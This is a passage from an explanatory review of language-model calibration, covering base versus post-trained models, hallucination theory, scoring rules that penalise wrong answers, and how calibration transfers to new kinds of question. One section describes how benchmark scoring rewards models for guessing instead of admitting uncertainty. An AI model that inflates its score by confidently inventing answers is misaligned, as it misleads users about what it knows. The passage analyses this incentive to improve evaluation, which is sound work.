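Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people or automatic checkers prefer. Kadavath and colleagues got their good results mainly from base models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models should be calibrated. Pre-training minimises the average of −log(probability given to the actual text). Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, its average loss is

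−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that training makes all the easy improvements, for which they have only partial proofs.

An improvement is easy only if the model can make it token by token. For example, to make every wording of "Paris" less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it needs some estimate of its answer before it writes anything. The theory therefore predicts calibration for short, direct answers, but not for long reasoning whose result the model cannot estimate in advance.

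Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed in meaning. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

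Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but a sizeable share of their sampled answers differed from it.

This calibration still depends on the distribution. The argument requires the model to have no easy improvements left on each test set separately, which is plausible only if the set resembles a fair-sized part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, because the usual answer in human writing is often wrong.

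### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning does not reward a model for keeping its token probabilities calibrated. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another, and scores one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it samples the answers in those proportions, it scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. If it always gives the more likely answer, it averages 0.6, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%.

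Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with post-training in two reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 for the base model on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and 0.074 after post-training. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for an open model, Olmo2-7B, after each of three stages of post-training. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the ECE of the model's average token probability was 0.163 after the first stage, 0.196 after the second and 0.212 after the third.

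The studies disagree about whether the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, harms calibration. Tan and colleagues found that it does. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in a model from another family, imitation left calibration close to the base model's, and later training on people's preferences caused most of the harm. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between answers rather than token probabilities, which may explain the difference. The length of training may also matter, since Xie and colleagues found that ECE reached a low point early in fine-tuning a Llama model on school science questions and then rose, as it had in their image classifier.

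Post-training distorts a model's confidence, but the confidence still helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues gave 14 chat models about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from five data sets, with two wordings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not noticeably better calibrated (the correlation was −0.21, well within chance). But accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures this ranking, rose from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. These models are now old, but the trend suggests that better models are also better at ranking their answers.

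The overall average includes some weak results. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the average AUROC was only 0.58, although the models answered its questions about as accurately as those in the other sets.

### Why a calibrated model can still invent facts

Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated language model will sometimes make things up, even if every statement in its training text is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts.

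Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next statement from the same source has about a 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%, chance of giving a birthday that is not in the text. A calibrated model reproduces such frequencies, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes should also be new. It cannot know those birthdays, and a guess is right about one time in 365, so nearly all of them will be false.

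Calibration here means that the model's own text has the right statistics, as if it were continuing a document. Under this result, an assistant can still avoid inventing birthdays. It can say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, or give each date a probability of 1/365, which is honest and calibrated. The argument also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer to problems the model has never seen. But the result implies that more calibration of this kind won't stop a model from making things up, and that post-training that does will move the model away from the statistics of its training text.

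### When a guess pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep inventing answers partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

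They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t, take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows what a model that is 60% sure can expect.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% |
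|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The choice of t can reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI published an example with the paper, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers selected to be hard. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. At a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4, although both would have done better to abstain every time and score zero. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any threshold above about 4%.

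Plaut and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on their chat models, deducting two points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers used 20 labelled questions to find the best cut-off for each model instead of applying the two-thirds threshold to its stated confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per hundred questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. Weak models gained most, but largely by abstaining on nearly every question.

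The scoring rule rewards a model for using its confidence, but it doesn't make the confidence accurate. The model described earlier gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on 95% of group A and 65% of group B. With a threshold of 75%, it answers everything and earns an average of 0.2 points per question on an equal mixture of the two groups. If all the questions come from group B, it still answers everything and loses an average of 0.4 points per question. Instructions that allow an agent to quit have the same limit, because the agent can only use a signal the model already has.

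### Training on one subject, testing on another

Several studies from 2026 calibrate a model on one kind of question and test it on another. They use different ways of measuring confidence.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state two percentages, one before reasoning and one after answering. The first estimates the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second estimates the probability that this particular answer is right. The reward for a percentage p, written as a fraction, is 1 − (p − y)², where y is the actual share of successes for the first percentage and, for the second, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer is right with probability q, the average penalty q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is smallest when p equals q, so the reward favors stating the true probability. All the training problems were math problems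 with numerical answers.

Ni and colleagues train their probe on a model's activations during its training on mathematics problems, together with an automatic checker's grade for each answer. The attempts come from every stage of the model's training, so they include early mistakes that the finished model no longer makes.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate confidence without knowing the correct answers in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They sample two answers to each calibration question, record whether they agree, and train a predictor of agreement that needs only one answer when deployed. The predictor's distribution-free guarantee covers only the prediction of agreement, and it no longer holds when the kind of question changes.

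Tan and colleagues feed a post-trained model's answer back into its base model and use the base model's token probabilities to estimate confidence. To avoid running both models, they also train a simple conversion from one model's activations to the other's, which requires questions but no answers.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test ordinary temperature scaling and their own method, which trains the model to spread its probability more evenly.

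In the table, "matching" means that the calibration and test questions were of the same kind. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Study and method | Calibrated on | Tested on | ECE, matching | ECE, new | AUROC, matching | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model | Mathematics | GPQA | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Same | Mathematics | TriviaQA | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
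| Same | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.028 | 0.296 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B model | Mathematics | GPQA | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Same | Mathematics | TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Same | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.022 | 0.399 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ni and colleagues, probe | Mathematics | Five factual sets | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Zollo and colleagues, predicted agreement | One mathematics set | Another | 0.046 | 0.095 | – | – |
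| Same | One question-answering set | Another | 0.119 | 0.157 | – | – |
| Tan and colleagues, base-model signal | One question-answering set | Another | Varies by set | No change on average | – | – |
| Tan and colleagues, temperature scaling | One question-answering set | Another | Varies by set | 0.089 higher on average | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues, temperature scaling, Llama | General instructions | Multiple choice | 0.022 | 0.251 | – | – |

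(The ECE and AUROC for the probe come from two slightly different versions of it.)

The best result came from the 30B model on GPQA. After training on numerical mathematics problems, it was almost as well calibrated on these multiple-choice science questions as on mathematics, and its confidence was useful for ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. Both models did badly on SimpleQA. The 7B model got 5% of those questions right, and its ECE implies an average confidence of about 35% if it was overconfident throughout. Its ECE was still much lower than the 0.72 it had before calibration training. The larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one on GPQA but worse on the two sets of factual questions.

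On GPQA and SimpleQA, the 7B model's confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast equal to its overall accuracy. The model gets 38% of GPQA questions right, so giving every answer 38% would score 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.24 (lower is better). The model's own score was slightly worse, at 0.246. On SimpleQA, a constant 5% would score 0.05, and the model scored 0.163. On TriviaQA the model did better than the constant forecast, scoring 0.173 against 0.233. The constant forecast requires knowing the overall accuracy, however, and nobody knows that for a new kind of question until someone has marked a sample of answers.

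### What the matching test misses

One of the methods that Finlay and colleagues used for comparison shows how misleading a good score on matching questions can be. It asks for a percentage only before the model reasons. On mathematics, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost the best of all, but an AUROC of 0.51. Its errors elsewhere fit a model that gives nearly every question about 80%:

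| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% |

This experiment is a real example of the fragile model with groups A and B. On the matching test, the problem was visible in the AUROC but not in the ECE.

Even together, ECE and AUROC on familiar kinds of question may not show how well a model's confidence will carry over to new ones. Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the first percentage had to predict whether one particular answer was correct and the second the overall success rate. On mathematics, the 7B model trained with swapped targets had a slightly lower ECE than the original (0.024 against 0.028) and a similar AUROC (0.79 against 0.81). But the original transferred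 better to SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.296, against 0.529 for the model with swapped targets.

The probe is the clearest case of calibration carrying over. When the model's accuracy fell from 64% on mathematics to 31% on the factual questions, the probe's confidence fell with it, while the model's stated confidence fell only from 97% to 91%. But the probe's ranking got noticeably worse. Agreement among ten samples ranked the factual answers slightly better (0.74), although it was far more overconfident. A probe of the same design trained only on the finished model's answers transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.176. Ni and colleagues suggest that their probe learned something more general from mistakes made at earlier stages of training. This fits the result, but the effect of those mistakes is hard to separate from other differences between the two sets of training data.

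Zollo and colleagues found that the simplest version of their method, which adjusts a model's token probabilities to match the agreement rate, did not carry over to a different set of mathematics questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.045 on matching mathematics questions but 0.140 on the other set, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted probabilities. A predictor that used the model's activations carried over better.

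For the base-model signal, a conversion trained on one set of questions worked as well on another set, on average, as a conversion trained on that second set, but that doesn't mean the confidence was right. When the base model was run directly, with no conversion, Llama's ECE was 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions. Zollo and colleagues also report that base-model confidence was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested.

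Temperature scaling did about as badly as the earlier experiments on images would suggest. For Llama, a temperature fitted to general instructions raised the ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.178 to 0.251, while one fitted to matching questions lowered it to 0.022. Fitting to general instructions also raised the ECE for one of the three other models, but lowered it for the other two.

Jin and colleagues' method lowered Llama's ECE on the same test to 0.105 after training on general instructions. But after training on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, the ECE was 0.175, hardly better than with no correction. If the method taught the model what it knows, more relevant examples should not make the results worse. More likely, the method mainly makes models less confident overall, which helps because post-trained models tend to be overconfident.

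### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

TriviaQA, SQuAD and GPQA are public, and their questions or the facts behind them may be in a model's pre-training text. Forecasting contests avoid this problem. No training text contains the answer to whether a bill will pass next month, and anyone can check the forecast later.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues tested models on forecasting-platform questions that opened after the models' training data ended. When asked only for a probability, the models were poorly calibrated. A system that searched the news and combined several forecasts from ordinary and specially trained models was nearly as well calibrated as the human crowd. It tended to hedge on questions where the crowd was almost certain.

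Forecasting contests test whether a model's confidence stays reliable on later questions, but not whether it stays reliable on new subjects. Each year's questions about elections, prices and sport resemble the previous year's, and Halawi and colleagues had trained their system on earlier questions of the same kind. Contest organisers also reveal the answers, so a forecaster can use them to correct its later probabilities, and this feedback makes calibration guarantees possible.

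The results are also noisier than you would expect from the number of questions. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 independent questions, chance alone could easily put its success rate anywhere from 72% to 88%. The margin of error is wider in practice because many contest questions depend on the same events, like the 200 companies exposed to one downturn.

### A general sense, or a local fit

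One could read these results as signs that broad training gives language models a general sense of what they know. Base models are calibrated on direct questions about many subjects, although nobody trained them to be. Better models rank their answers better. A probe trained only on mathematics lowered its confidence by about the right amount on factual questions, and the 30B model trained by Finlay and colleagues ranked its trivia answers better than its mathematical ones. None of this would happen if confidence only reflected past scores on each subject.

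Others could answer that each gain holds only on data like the test sets. A temperature fitted to one dataset can worsen calibration on another, both models calibrated on mathematics were far too confident on SimpleQA, and the base-model signal was ten times worse on one set of factual questions than on another. The theory that explains calibration in base models applies only when the test questions resemble the training text.

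The evidence supports the first reading for how a model ranks its answers by confidence and the second for the percentages it gives. In every transfer test in the table that measured ranking, right answers still tended to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, though sometimes only barely. But a model that states 80% confidence may be right 80% of the time on one kind of question and 60% or 10% of the time on another. Users can often correct the percentages by marking a small sample of answers to the new kind of question, as Plaut and colleagues did with 20 questions. Users who can't mark a sample have no good way to tell which of the two models in the swapped-target experiment theirs resembles.

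The favourable tests are also easier than they look. Their questions were new to the calibration step, but most concerned facts and methods that human writing covers well, so they were probably not new to the model. A harder test would use questions on which the model's training text clearly supports a wrong answer. The model's sampled answers would then agree with each other, its token probabilities would be high, and a probe would detect the error only if it had been trained on similar mistakes.
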